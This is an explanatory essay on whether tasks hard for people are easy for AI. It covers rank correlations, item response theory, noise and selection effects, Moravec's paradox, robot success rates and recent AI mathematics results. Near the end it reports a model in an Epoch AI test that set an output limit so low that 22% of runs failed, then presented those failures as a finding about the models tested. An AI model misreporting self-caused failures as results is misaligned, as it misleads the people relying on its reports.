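# How Task Difficulty Differs Between People and AI Systems

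## What a difficulty ordering is and how two are compared

Some tasks are hard for most people and easy for computers, and others are the reverse. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but almost anyone can draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s, but image software did not match people at locating the cats until the 2010s.

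If we rank a large set of tasks from easiest to hardest, once for people and once for an AI system, how alike are the two rankings? The answer matters to anyone who interprets a model's exam results as they would a student's, because they are assuming that a solver who manages the hard questions will also manage the easy ones. Researchers study this question by comparing people and models on items, which are single questions, puzzles, images or game positions on which success can be scored. A difficulty ordering ranks items from easiest to hardest for a particular person, model or group.

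Writers make three claims about how the two orderings relate, and often fail to distinguish them. The strongest is that the orderings are reversed, meaning that the correlation is negative and items that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines. Many people take this to be the lesson of Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to build machines that reason than machines that see and move. A weaker claim is that the orderings are barely related. The correlation is then near zero, and knowing that people struggle with an item doesn't help predict whether a model will. The third claim is that the orderings mostly agree, with a clearly positive correlation and some exceptions that people remember because they are odd.

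Erdil's essay opens with the statement that difficulty for people "at best weakly correlates" with difficulty for AI, describes the order as "reversed" for multiplication and cats, and ends by rejecting the view that the two are unrelated. These statements are consistent because the reversal concerns two tasks and the weak correlation concerns tasks in general. But this one pair can't show how the two orderings compare overall. With only two tasks, the correlation must be either +1 or −1, and two long orderings that agree fairly well will still contain many reversed pairs.

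### Measures of difficulty

The most direct measure of an item's difficulty is its success rate, meaning the share of solvers, or of repeated attempts by one solver, that get it right. The two sides of a comparison often rest on very different amounts of data. For the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), the human success rate of an item is the average of three judgments, so it can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The model success rate is the average of 162 answers per item, from six orderings of the clues in each of 27 model conditions. This average doesn't show how much the conditions differ, since an item that half of them always solve and half never solve gets the same 50% as an item that every condition solves half the time.

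Solving time distinguishes items with similar success rates. For example, nearly 100% of patient adults may correctly solve both a sum that takes ten seconds and one that takes ten minutes. But a program's solving time depends on its hardware, so time measures difficulty better for people than for models.

Testing enough people is expensive, so many studies use ratings and labels instead. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, list the usual ones: the school grade of a question, an expert's rating of easy, medium or hard, the number of reasoning steps in the solution, and the length of the question or answer. None of these measures how often people fail. A grade label, for example, reflects roughly when schools teach the material, and a grade 8 question can be trivial for anyone who has had the lesson. Kordi and colleagues report that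 such labels mostly track difficulty for language models weakly or not at all. This finding applies only to the labels, and human success rates on the same questions may or may not track difficulty for the models better.

*Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) gives direct evidence that surface features are poor stand-ins for difficulty, both for people and for models. The study computed features such as sentence length, word rarity and readability for 3,647 items from a dataset in which the task is to judge how one sentence bears on another. Together, the features explained less than 5% of the variation in how much human annotators disagreed, and less than 10% of the variation in any measure of how hard the items were for three small language models to learn. Items that annotators disagreed about more did tend to be harder for the models.

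That last link does not hold everywhere. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that mark short written answers, found that agreement among human raters did not predict how well the models marked. The estimate was near zero, but its uncertainty was wide enough that a modest relationship could still exist. Disagreement is also an awkward measure of difficulty, because people may disagree about a vague question that nobody finds hard, or agree on the same wrong answer.

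### Item response theory

Raw success rates depend on who attempted the item. If only strong solvers reach the last page of a test, the last page looks easier than it is. Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical model that deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each item and the ability of each solver together, from a table of right and wrong answers. The simplest version, which *The Rasch model (1PLM)* sets out, has one parameter per item:

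P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

In the one-parameter model, a solver's chance of getting an item right depends only on the gap between the solver's ability and the item's difficulty. Take three items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1.5. A solver with ability 0 has a 73% chance on the easiest, 50% on the middle one and 18% on the hardest. For a solver with ability 0.5, the chances are 82%, 62% and 27%. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a solver has an even chance of getting it right. The Iowa Reading Research Center (2020) interprets difficulty the same way for a version with two parameters per item. Kordi and colleagues fitted the one-parameter model with language models in place of students, using answers from more than 4,000 of them on each of six standard test sets.

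In the worked example, the stronger solver does better on every item, but the order of the items is the same for both solvers. Any one-parameter model has a single difficulty ordering for everybody, so fitting one jointly to people and language models assumes that the two groups share an ordering, which is the question being studied. The alternative is to estimate difficulties separately for people and for language models and then compare the two lists. Each list has its own arbitrary zero, so the comparison can show whether the same items are harder in both lists, but not whether a given item is harder for language models than for people. The two-parameter model relaxes the assumption somewhat by letting the chance of success rise more steeply with ability on some items than on others. The curves can then cross, so weak and strong solvers can have different orderings.

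When every solver has attempted every item, the one-parameter model ranks the items in the same order as their success rates. It is useful when some solvers have not attempted some items.

### Rank correlation

A rank correlation, most often Spearman's rho, is the usual measure of how closely two orderings agree. It ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical orderings. Here is the calculation for six items with invented success rates.

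| Item | People's success rate | People's rank | Model's success rate | Model's rank | Rank difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1 | 80% | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 95% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 75% | 3 | 50% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 60% | 4 | 85% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 40% | 5 | 30% | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| F | 15% | 6 | 40% | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12. With n items and no ties, rho is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 72/210, or 0.66. Most people would call that fair agreement, but 4 of the 15 possible pairs are reversed, so anecdotes of disagreement would be easy to find.

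Rho uses only ranks, so it does not measure how well the model does overall. If the model's success rate fell by twenty points on every item, rho would stay at 0.66. A model can therefore do much worse or much better than people and still have exactly the same difficulty ordering.

When a list is short, a single item can change the correlation a lot. Suppose the model starts to fail on A, the easiest item for people, and A drops to the bottom of the model's list. Rho falls from 0.66 to 0.03, although the correlation for the other five items is still 0.80. A correlation near zero can come from a general lack of relationship or from one extreme exception, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

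Real comparisons can be nearly as short. *HUME* (2025), a comparison of people and models on text tasks, correlates their scores over 19 combinations of task and language. The overall rho is 0.52, and the values for nine individual models range from 0.30 to 0.57. With 19 points, a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval around 0.52 at very roughly 0.1 to 0.8. The result is therefore evidence against a reversal but is consistent with anything from weak to strong agreement. The nine models' correlations are not independent confirmations, because they all use the same human scores.

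### Noise in the measurements

Even with a long list, an observed correlation is usually too low, because nobody measures difficulty exactly. Measurement reliability is a number from 0 to 1 that says how closely a measured ordering would repeat with new solvers or new attempts. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, defines it as the proportion of the observed variation that is not measurement error. The effect on a correlation follows a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

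observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.4, or about 0.38. This formula is for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and is only approximate for rank correlations.

A difficulty ordering is unreliable when it is based on only a few answers per item. If the true success rates of a set of items are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, one answer per item, each from a different person, gives a reliability of 0.33. Three answers give 0.60, ten give 0.83 and thirty give 0.94. With three answers per item, a true correlation of 0.6 between the difficulties for people and for a model would be measured as about 0.46, even if the model's difficulties were known perfectly. The even spread is a generous assumption, because reliability is lower when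 success rates are closer together.

Random noise pulls a correlation towards zero, whether the true correlation is positive or negative. It can make two orderings look barely related when they mostly agree or when they are reversed, but it does not systematically make agreement look like reversal. So a reported correlation near zero is the weakest of the three kinds of finding unless the reliabilities are reported with it.

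Researchers can reverse the formula by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) did this for image recognition in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*. They showed 1,472 people images for a tenth of a second each and asked which of two objects had appeared. They then split the trials randomly into halves, calculated a pattern of performance from each half, and used the correlation between the two patterns as the reliability. After the correction, a network that behaved exactly like the pooled human data would be expected to score 1.0, however few trials there were.

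Schumacker notes that the correction for item difficulties should use the reliability of the item measures, not the reliability of the test, which describes how well the test separates the people who take it. An exam can rank its students reliably and still leave the difficulty of individual questions uncertain if few students took it.

The correction also gives erratic estimates when reliabilities are low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* includes a small simulation with realistic values from psychological tests. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, though no correlation can exceed 1. Schumacker advises reporting estimates above 1 as 1.0. He also repeats a warning that corrected values are unsuited to significance tests and don't replace precise measurement. Collecting more human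 answers per item is better than adjusting the correlation afterwards.

### A narrow range of difficulty

A correlation also shrinks when the items are all about equally hard. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) describes a study of 150 adults with diabetes that found a correlation of 0.85 between waist measurement and body mass index. The correlation was weak or missing within the middle band of body mass index, and the researchers concluded that waist measurements were especially informative for patients in that band. Bland and Altman divided a different sample, with an overall correlation of 0.82, into bands of body mass index, and the correlation was lower in every band. The drop comes from the narrower range, not from anything about the patients. Body mass index varies less within a band, so it accounts for less of the variation in waist size. If everyone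 had the same index, the correlation would be zero.

The same arithmetic applies to test items. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, halving the spread of human difficulty lowers a correlation of 0.6 to about 0.35. Noise lowers it further, because the measurement error stays the same while the real differences between items shrink. Suppose a human-easy set, meaning items chosen because most people solve them, has true success rates spread evenly between 80 and 100%. Three human answers per item then give a reliability of about 0.10, compared with 0.60 for the full range. On such a set, a correlation near zero is close to what one should expect whatever the true relationship is.

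Choosing items by their difficulty for both people and models is riskier, because it can produce a negative correlation between the two difficulties even when the full set of items has none. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that the supposed reversal, in which tasks that are easy for people are hard for AI and vice versa, appears when people ignore the tasks that are easy for both and the tasks that are hard for both.

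### Comparing types of task and comparing items

Finally, the sign of a correlation can depend on which items are pooled. Imagine three multiplication problems and three photographs of cats. Longer numbers and more cluttered photographs are harder for both people and an old computer, so the two orderings are identical within each type. But every photograph is easier than every multiplication problem for people, and harder for the computer. Rho is therefore +1 within each type but −0.54 across all six items. The opposite can happen too. If the photographs are easier for both people and the computer, but the computer's order within each type is the reverse of people's, rho is −1 within each type and +0.54 across all six items.

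Bland and Altman mention a familiar example of how pooling data can mislead. Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size correlates with spelling ability because older children have bigger feet and spell better. Similarly, people and models may both do worse on physics than on spelling but struggle with quite different physics questions.

A category-level comparison ranks types of task by their average difficulty, while an item-level comparison ranks individual items. The 0.52 in *HUME* is a category-level figure, so it bears on which kinds of text task are hard for both people and models, but doesn't show whether the same texts are hard for both. The category level may be enough for deciding what sort of work to give a model, but someone deciding which of its answers to check needs the item level.

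Rajalingham and colleagues compared people and neural networks on the same data in two ways, by object and by single image. Their images showed 24 kinds of object, from many angles and against unrelated backgrounds. The networks predicted well which objects people would confuse with which. To compare single images, the researchers subtracted the average performance for each object, which removed differences due to some objects being harder in general. About half of the variation in human performance across images remained, and every network they tested failed to predict it, even after correction for noise. Five further people outside the main pool largely reproduced the human pattern, so there was a real ordering to predict. The networks date from before 2018, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but if the researchers had compared only objects, they would have reported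 that people and machines find the same things hard.

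## The view that machines find hard what people find easy

The claim that tasks hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa, comes from robotics and originally concerned broad kinds of task, not single items. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He was describing how hard a skill is to build, not how often a finished machine fails. His claim does not imply that checkers positions more people get wrong are easier for a computer.

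Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) reports that by 1965 programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as first-year college students. When laboratories attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 Moravec's university had built chess computers that ranked among the world's top 100 players, but someone had to type in the moves. Robots that could find and move ordinary chess pieces were still unreliable.

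Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on an early block-stacking robot. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he recalled that the robot needed hundreds of small programs. Even the rule against using blocks already in the tower turned out to be complicated. He concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, blamed researchers for equating intelligence with what educated scientists like themselves found challenging, such as chess and calculus, and leaving out what small children do without effort, such as telling a cup from a chair.

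In 1994, the psychologist Steven Pinker summarized these observations as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His summary covers all problems, while Moravec had compared a few adult tests with the abilities of an infant. Arvind Narayanan's objection that the reversal comes from which tasks researchers choose to study applies mainly to Pinker's broader claim.

### The evolutionary argument

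Moravec begins his explanation with the age of the skills. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has kept the changes that made them better at it. Large parts of the human brain now do this work very efficiently. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to improve it, and people are not very good at it. A machine built to match people therefore has to meet a much higher standard in perception than in reasoning.

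Moravec argued that the difficulty of building machine perception surprised people because evolutionarily old skills run mostly without awareness and everybody has them. Someone can cross a cluttered room without noticing any difficulty, but will notice the effort of long multiplication and take it as a sign that the problem itself is hard.

Moravec also estimated the size of the gap. He compared the human retina with computer vision programs and calculated that a computer would need a billion computations per second to match the retina and ten trillion to match a whole brain. He judged the average computer of 1991 to be a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times less powerful at perception and movement.

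Minsky argued, without appealing to evolution, that common sense is hard to program because it is so varied. In *Uncommon Sense*, another section of his book, he writes that a 1956 program for logic and a 1961 program for calculus each contained no more than about a hundred facts, most of them much alike. A child building a house of blocks has to know about shape, colour, space, time, support and balance, and Minsky thought that each kind of knowledge needed its own form of representation. Language models have weakened that argument because they learn from text, so nobody has to design a representation for each subject. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, writes that they are making great progress in reasoning, planning and common sense, although physical work brings further problems.

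### Erdil's version

Ege Erdil accepts part of Moravec's argument but thinks that a skill's evolutionary age alone can't determine how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is quite old, for example, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do.

Erdil begins with how much information evolution could have stored in the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and storing their strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which come to 750 megabytes at two bits each. Erdil puts the figure at 400 megabytes. On either figure, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to list the connection strengths. It can specify the brain's layout, its method of learning and some instincts, but each person has to learn the rest.

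So evolution improved the design of a brain that trains itself, rather than training it the way engineers train a neural network. Erdil estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations in roughly its first thirty years. Current AI systems use more computation than that and far more data, so he infers that the brain has better algorithms for the things it still does better. He expects to find those algorithms in skills that are old and where being good made a large difference to survival or reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. General reasoning is too recent. Communication is old, but a good communicator gains little in a species whose other members are bad at it.

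Erdil's figures also count against the idea that robots were held back mainly by slow computers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls predicting that a $10,000 computer would reach ten trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. Erdil's estimate for the brain is at least ten times higher than Moravec's, and he considers a single H100, a chip used for AI, similar to the brain in raw processing power. Household robots still haven't arrived, although the computing power became available more or less on time.

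Finally, Erdil thinks people call a task easy when they differ little in how well they do it. Nobody's metabolism is ten times more efficient than a neighbour's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another, so mathematics looks hard. Heavy evolutionary selection leaves little variation in a skill, so he predicts that the larger the gap between the median person and the best performers after equal training, the earlier AI should be able to do the task.

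The condition about equal training is hard to meet in practice. Concert pianists are far better than the median person at a manual skill, but they have also practised for thousands of hours more. The test also fails for tasks that nobody can do. Erdil mentions that language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them. No person can do this, so the gap between people is zero, and the test would wrongly put it among the last tasks for machines to manage. Erdil presents the gap as one signal among many, and it seems most useful for tasks that ordinary people can attempt.

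### His forecasts and the case of vision

In December 2024, Erdil expected four kinds of work to be automated first, at least in part: the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, arts such as fiction and music, and much of what senior managers do remotely. He expected the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because it takes dexterity. He did not include all in-person jobs in this second group, and gave teachers and pharmacists as exceptions.

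Two years later the broad division has held. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that AI agents' scores on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within 6 percentage points of people. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, success on Terminal-Bench, another set of computer tasks, rose from 20% to 77.3% in about a year. Newman wrote in September 2026 that virtually all the visible progress was in work done inside a computer.

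This is only modest support for the theory. Chatbots could already write code in December 2024, and robots were already behind, so the forecast was not risky. Test scores also don't show how much of a job has been automated, which makes the order within Erdil's first group hard to check. Some abstract work has lagged too. *Inside the AI Index* lists financial analysis and multi-step planning among AI's weak points, and neither is an ancient skill or requires dexterity.

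Computer vision is a bigger problem for the evolutionary argument. Object recognition was one of the first big successes of modern neural networks, but by that argument it should have been one of the last human abilities for machines to match, because sight is very old and animals depend on it. In 2012 a network named AlexNet won ImageNet, a photograph-labelling contest, by a wide margin. By Erdil's dating, programs could find the cats in a photograph as well as people do before any program could hold a general conversation. Robots still struggle to pick out an object in clutter or judge where to grasp it, and current models fail some visual puzzles that people find trivial. But machines could do much of what Moravec offered as a standard example of a hard problem before they could do software engineering.

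Erdil can explain this success, because his forecasts also depend on data, and a network can train on far more photographs than anyone sees in a lifetime. But this explanation attributes the success to the data, and the evolutionary part of his theory would have predicted the opposite.

### Robots in late 2026

Movement is the best remaining case for the view. Demonstration videos are poor evidence of what robots can do. Newman warns that a video may show the only success in a hundred attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do. Success rates over a series of trials are better evidence, although most come from the companies that make or use the robots.

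The most informative household test was by Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, which tried its Helix 2.5 system in September in 30 homes where the robots had never trained (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and they completed the whole task in 56% of trials. Robots have done less well in public competitions. *机器人进家门？价格不能超过冰箱* (辰聪, 2026), a Chinese commentary on home robots, describes the first household event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August, where robots scratched wardrobes and washing machines and pulled off door handles.

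The *AI Index Report 2026* gives a lower figure, putting robots' success at "real household tasks" at 12%, against 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the 12% to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities, on which the best team completed 12.4% of tasks in full. Because BEHAVIOR-1K is also a simulation, the gap between the two scores can't come from the difference between simulation and reality. It probably has more to do with the length and variety of the activities.

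Factory results are much better. At a BMW plant, according to Salvador, an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours of operation, roughly one every 50 seconds. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, and another that did one step in making seat belts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with a worker's 18. Each of these robots does one job at one station. The manager of one manufacturer told Xinhua that robots still can't run an entire production flow without people.

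In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the evidence task by task for the research group Epoch AI. The table combines some of their figures with the later ones.

| Task | Setting | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing varied goods | Warehouses | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Rivière and Denain |
| Folding towels | Commercial laundry | 99% of towels accepted | Rivière and Denain |
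| Separating pieces of one type of fabric | Garment factories | 97% | Xinhua |
| Moving 23 kg boxes, one every 120 seconds | Siemens factory in Nanjing | Over 94% | 辰聪 |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Developer's tests | 95% | Rivière and Denain |
| Folding jeans and other harder items | Developer's tests | 75% | Rivière and Denain |
| Tidying, folding towels, making beds | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% | Salvador |

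All these tasks use the same ancient abilities to see, reach and grip, yet the success rates range from 56% to over 99%. Warehouses and factories, unlike homes, can be arranged to suit the robot. In its announcement *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence similarly writes that the biggest challenge is doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects, rather than agility or dexterity.

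The evolutionary age of a skill also gives the wrong order of difficulty for types of movement. Animals moved around long before any of them had hands, so by Moravec's argument, moving around should be harder for robots than handling things. Rivière and Denain found the reverse. Robots already deliver food, carry goods through warehouses and inspect underwater equipment, while most handling tasks remain in the laboratory. 辰聪 notes that robots can now beat people in a half-marathon. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference to physics. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

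Moravec himself was too optimistic about how soon robots would be able to handle physical objects. He expected that between about 2000 and 2010 robots would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain still classed cooking as early-stage research, and they knew of no robot, apart from specialised kitchen machines, that had made pasta or a salad.

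### Plentiful text and scarce movement data

A rival explanation is that machines learn whatever people have recorded in bulk. Language models trained on a large share of all books and the web, but no comparable record exists of the forces and finger positions involved in making a bed. 辰聪 quotes one Chinese technology executive's estimate that collecting enough data for home robots would take more than a hundred years at the present rate.

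Figure's trials come close to a direct test of this explanation. The company also tested a version of its system that had not trained on its large dataset of human behaviour but had the same chore-specific data and other training conditions. That version completed 9% of trials, compared with 56% for the full one. This is a single company's experiment on three kinds of chore, but the chores' evolutionary history was the same for both versions, so it can't explain the difference. Figure is acting on this result. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing housework.

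The amount of training data also explains the cases that don't fit a skill's evolutionary age. Photographs were plentiful, and computer vision improved early. Simulators can generate almost unlimited practice at walking and balancing, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a movement controller trained entirely in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. Simulators are worse at modeling soft materials and the forces between a hand and an object, and robots still do badly at tasks that involve them.

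Part of the gap comes from hardware rather than learning of either kind, so training robots on more video of people folding shirts won't close it. Newman points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and some two dozen ways of bending. Engineers have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot's fingertip, but none that survive heavy use.

The data explanation doesn't account for why people need so little data. A child learns to stack blocks without watching millions of hours of other children doing it, plausibly because of inherited learning methods of the kind Erdil describes. His theory and the data explanation are therefore compatible, but they lead to different predictions. If scarce data is the main obstacle, robots should catch up quickly as recordings accumulate, and the reversal Moravec saw will prove temporary. If the brain's algorithms for movement are as good as Erdil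 thinks, robots will need far more practice than people to learn each new skill, and they will still lag at physical work well after data stops being scarce.

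## The view that the reversal comes from which tasks are studied

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the reversal is an illusion. In January 2026 he wrote in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox, although AI pioneers he respects repeat it as fact. Testing it would mean measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting one difficulty against the other. He argues that AI researchers who say the paradox holds up are considering only the tasks that people in their field find interesting.

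He divides tasks into four groups. Some are easy for both people and AI, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is. Programmers solve thousands of these every day with little notice. Others are hard for both, as far as anyone knows, such as identifying hit songs, predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Research on these makes almost no progress, so people rarely discuss them either.

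The other two groups get the attention. One contains tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing soccer, which make good tests of progress. The other contains tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web, which companies invest in heavily because they are so useful. Anyone who looks only at these two groups will see a strong negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI.

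### A worked example

Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each group. Whether a task is easy for people then doesn't help predict whether it is easy for AI, so the correlation is 0. Now suppose researchers study every task that is easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse, but only a fifth of the rest. The table shows how many of each 100 they study.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
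| Easy for people | 20 | 100 |
| Hard for people | 100 | 20 |

When half the tasks are easy for people and half are also easy for AI, the correlation is the share of tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, minus the share that are easy for only one. Here that is 40/240 − 200/240, or about −0.67, although no task has become easier or harder for people or AI.

Leaving out tasks that are easy for both people and AI systems, or hard for both, can also hide real agreement. If there are 150 tasks of each of these two kinds, and 50 of each kind that is easy for one and hard for the other, the true correlation in difficulty is +0.5. If a study includes only a fifth of the tasks on which the two agree, but all of the others, it finds a correlation of −0.25.

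The one-fifth figure is invented, and nobody knows the real fraction. But some test makers do drop tasks in the way Narayanan describes. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. They removed a basic chart-making task, already easy for people, because the best model could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try.

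Narayanan's argument is consistent with individual examples of the reversal, such as soccer, which is still easy for people and hard for robots. The selection effect means only that we can't generalize from such examples to tasks as a whole.

### Does the argument leave a low correlation?

An online forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, gives a similar explanation based on memory. It argues that people remember the surprising cases and forget tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as single-digit arithmetic, or hard for both, such as planning the shortest route through many cities. The post concludes that there should be "little to no correlation at all" between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for computers.

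That conclusion doesn't follow, because a biased sample is equally poor evidence for a negative correlation and for a correlation of zero. In the worked example, a measured −0.67 corresponds to a true value of 0 only because researchers ignored exactly four-fifths of the agreeing tasks. If they had ignored nine-tenths, the same −0.67 would correspond to a true correlation of +0.33. Erdil's statement that the two difficulties correlate weakly at best has the same problem, insofar as he relies on well-known examples.

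Narayanan doesn't estimate the correlation. He writes that the paradox has no predictive power, but his argument can't establish this, because an untested rule may still predict well.

A commenter on the forum post doubts that a single correlation means much. The commenter thinks difficulty has many separate scales, such as one for recognising objects and one for manipulating symbols, and that the range from easy to very difficult for people covers only a small part of each scale. People and computers could rank tasks almost identically within every scale, even if most tasks were trivial for one and practically impossible for the other. The earlier example of multiplication problems and cat photographs is a small case of this.

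### NP-complete problems

Narayanan also places NP-complete problems among the tasks that are hard for both people and AI. He writes that there are strong mathematical reasons to think they will always be hard for AI. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the standard example, 3-SAT. The input is a logical formula made of clauses such as "x or y or not z", joined by "and". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true.

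Checking one assignment of true or false values to the variables is quick, but 30 variables allow about a billion assignments. A method that solved every 3-SAT formula in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length, would give a polynomial-time method for every other NP-complete problem. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Their belief concerns the worst case. It means that any method will be slow on some formulas once they are long enough, but most formulas that come up in practice may still be easy. This limit applies to any solver, including a person working by hand, though it doesn't show that people and AI rank particular formulas in the same order of difficulty.

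Below that limit, a computer can try a billion choices within minutes, while a person checking one every second would need more than thirty years. So a tangled formula with 30 variables is hard for people and easy for a computer, even though 3-SAT as a whole is NP-complete.

The worst case is slightly easier than experts had assumed. The exponential time hypothesis stated that the time needed for 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved this false by finding an algorithm whose time grows more slowly. The main part of its running time is 2 raised to a constant times n × log log n / √(log n), according to Computational Complexity.

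This makes little practical difference. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the factor multiplying n is still 1 at 65,536 variables. It falls to one half only when the number of variables has 78 digits. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out that the result also does not show that NP-complete problems have a fast general solution.

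### Closed and open domains

Narayanan also questions whether "reasoning" is a single skill that could be easy or hard for AI. Moravec had praised STRIPS, an early program that planned how to stack blocks. Narayanan replies that such programs work well only in closed domains like chess, where someone can specify all the rules, and fail quickly on real-world problems. Reasoning in open domains such as law requires common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for AI, so they can't consistently say that reasoning in general is easy for it.

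He suggests that AI might do worse in open domains because it lacks feedback and knowledge there. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments as quickly and accurately. A medical system can't reason far beyond what medicine has discovered. Both problems also limit people, and neither depends on evolution.

Narayanan believes that trust in the paradox has caused both alarm and false comfort. People who think reasoning is easy for machines expect superhuman scientists and executives soon, and some want to fund AI science at the expense of human scientists. People who think physical skills are hard for machines may dismiss the risks that robots pose to jobs and safety. He warns that robotics could advance suddenly, as computer vision did around 2012. The main ideas behind that advance largely existed before Moravec's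 1988 book, but researchers had not yet run them on graphics chips. Narayanan bases his claim that these attitudes are common mostly on his own experience of the field.

The distinction between closed and open domains is also a rule about what is hard for AI, so it needs testing too, and mathematics provides one test. In January, Narayanan called superhuman AI reasoning a myth. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of them were full solutions and that the problems came from most broad areas of mathematics. Later that month, a model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is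 about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

These proofs refute the broad claim that superhuman reasoning is a myth, but they fit Narayanan's point about feedback. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) explains that models can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They can therefore practise mathematics much as a chess program practises chess. Most office work involves other people and the wider world, which developers can't simulate nearly as well. Still, research mathematics is not narrow, whereas Narayanan described the closed domains where older reasoning programs succeed as "extremely narrow".

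The 372 problems came from about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model. The other 3,600 or more remained hard for both people and AI, and they received far less attention than the successes, as we would expect from Narayanan's argument. But even the full set can't show how the two difficulty orderings compare, because people had solved none of the problems. Their success rate was zero on every one, and a correlation can be calculated only when both success rates vary.

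Epoch AI's tests provide evidence about more open-ended work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's researchers gave six models 11 tasks in October, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The leading models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, and Hong and colleagues write that the work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected. In one experiment, a model set the output limit so low that 22% of runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

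Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

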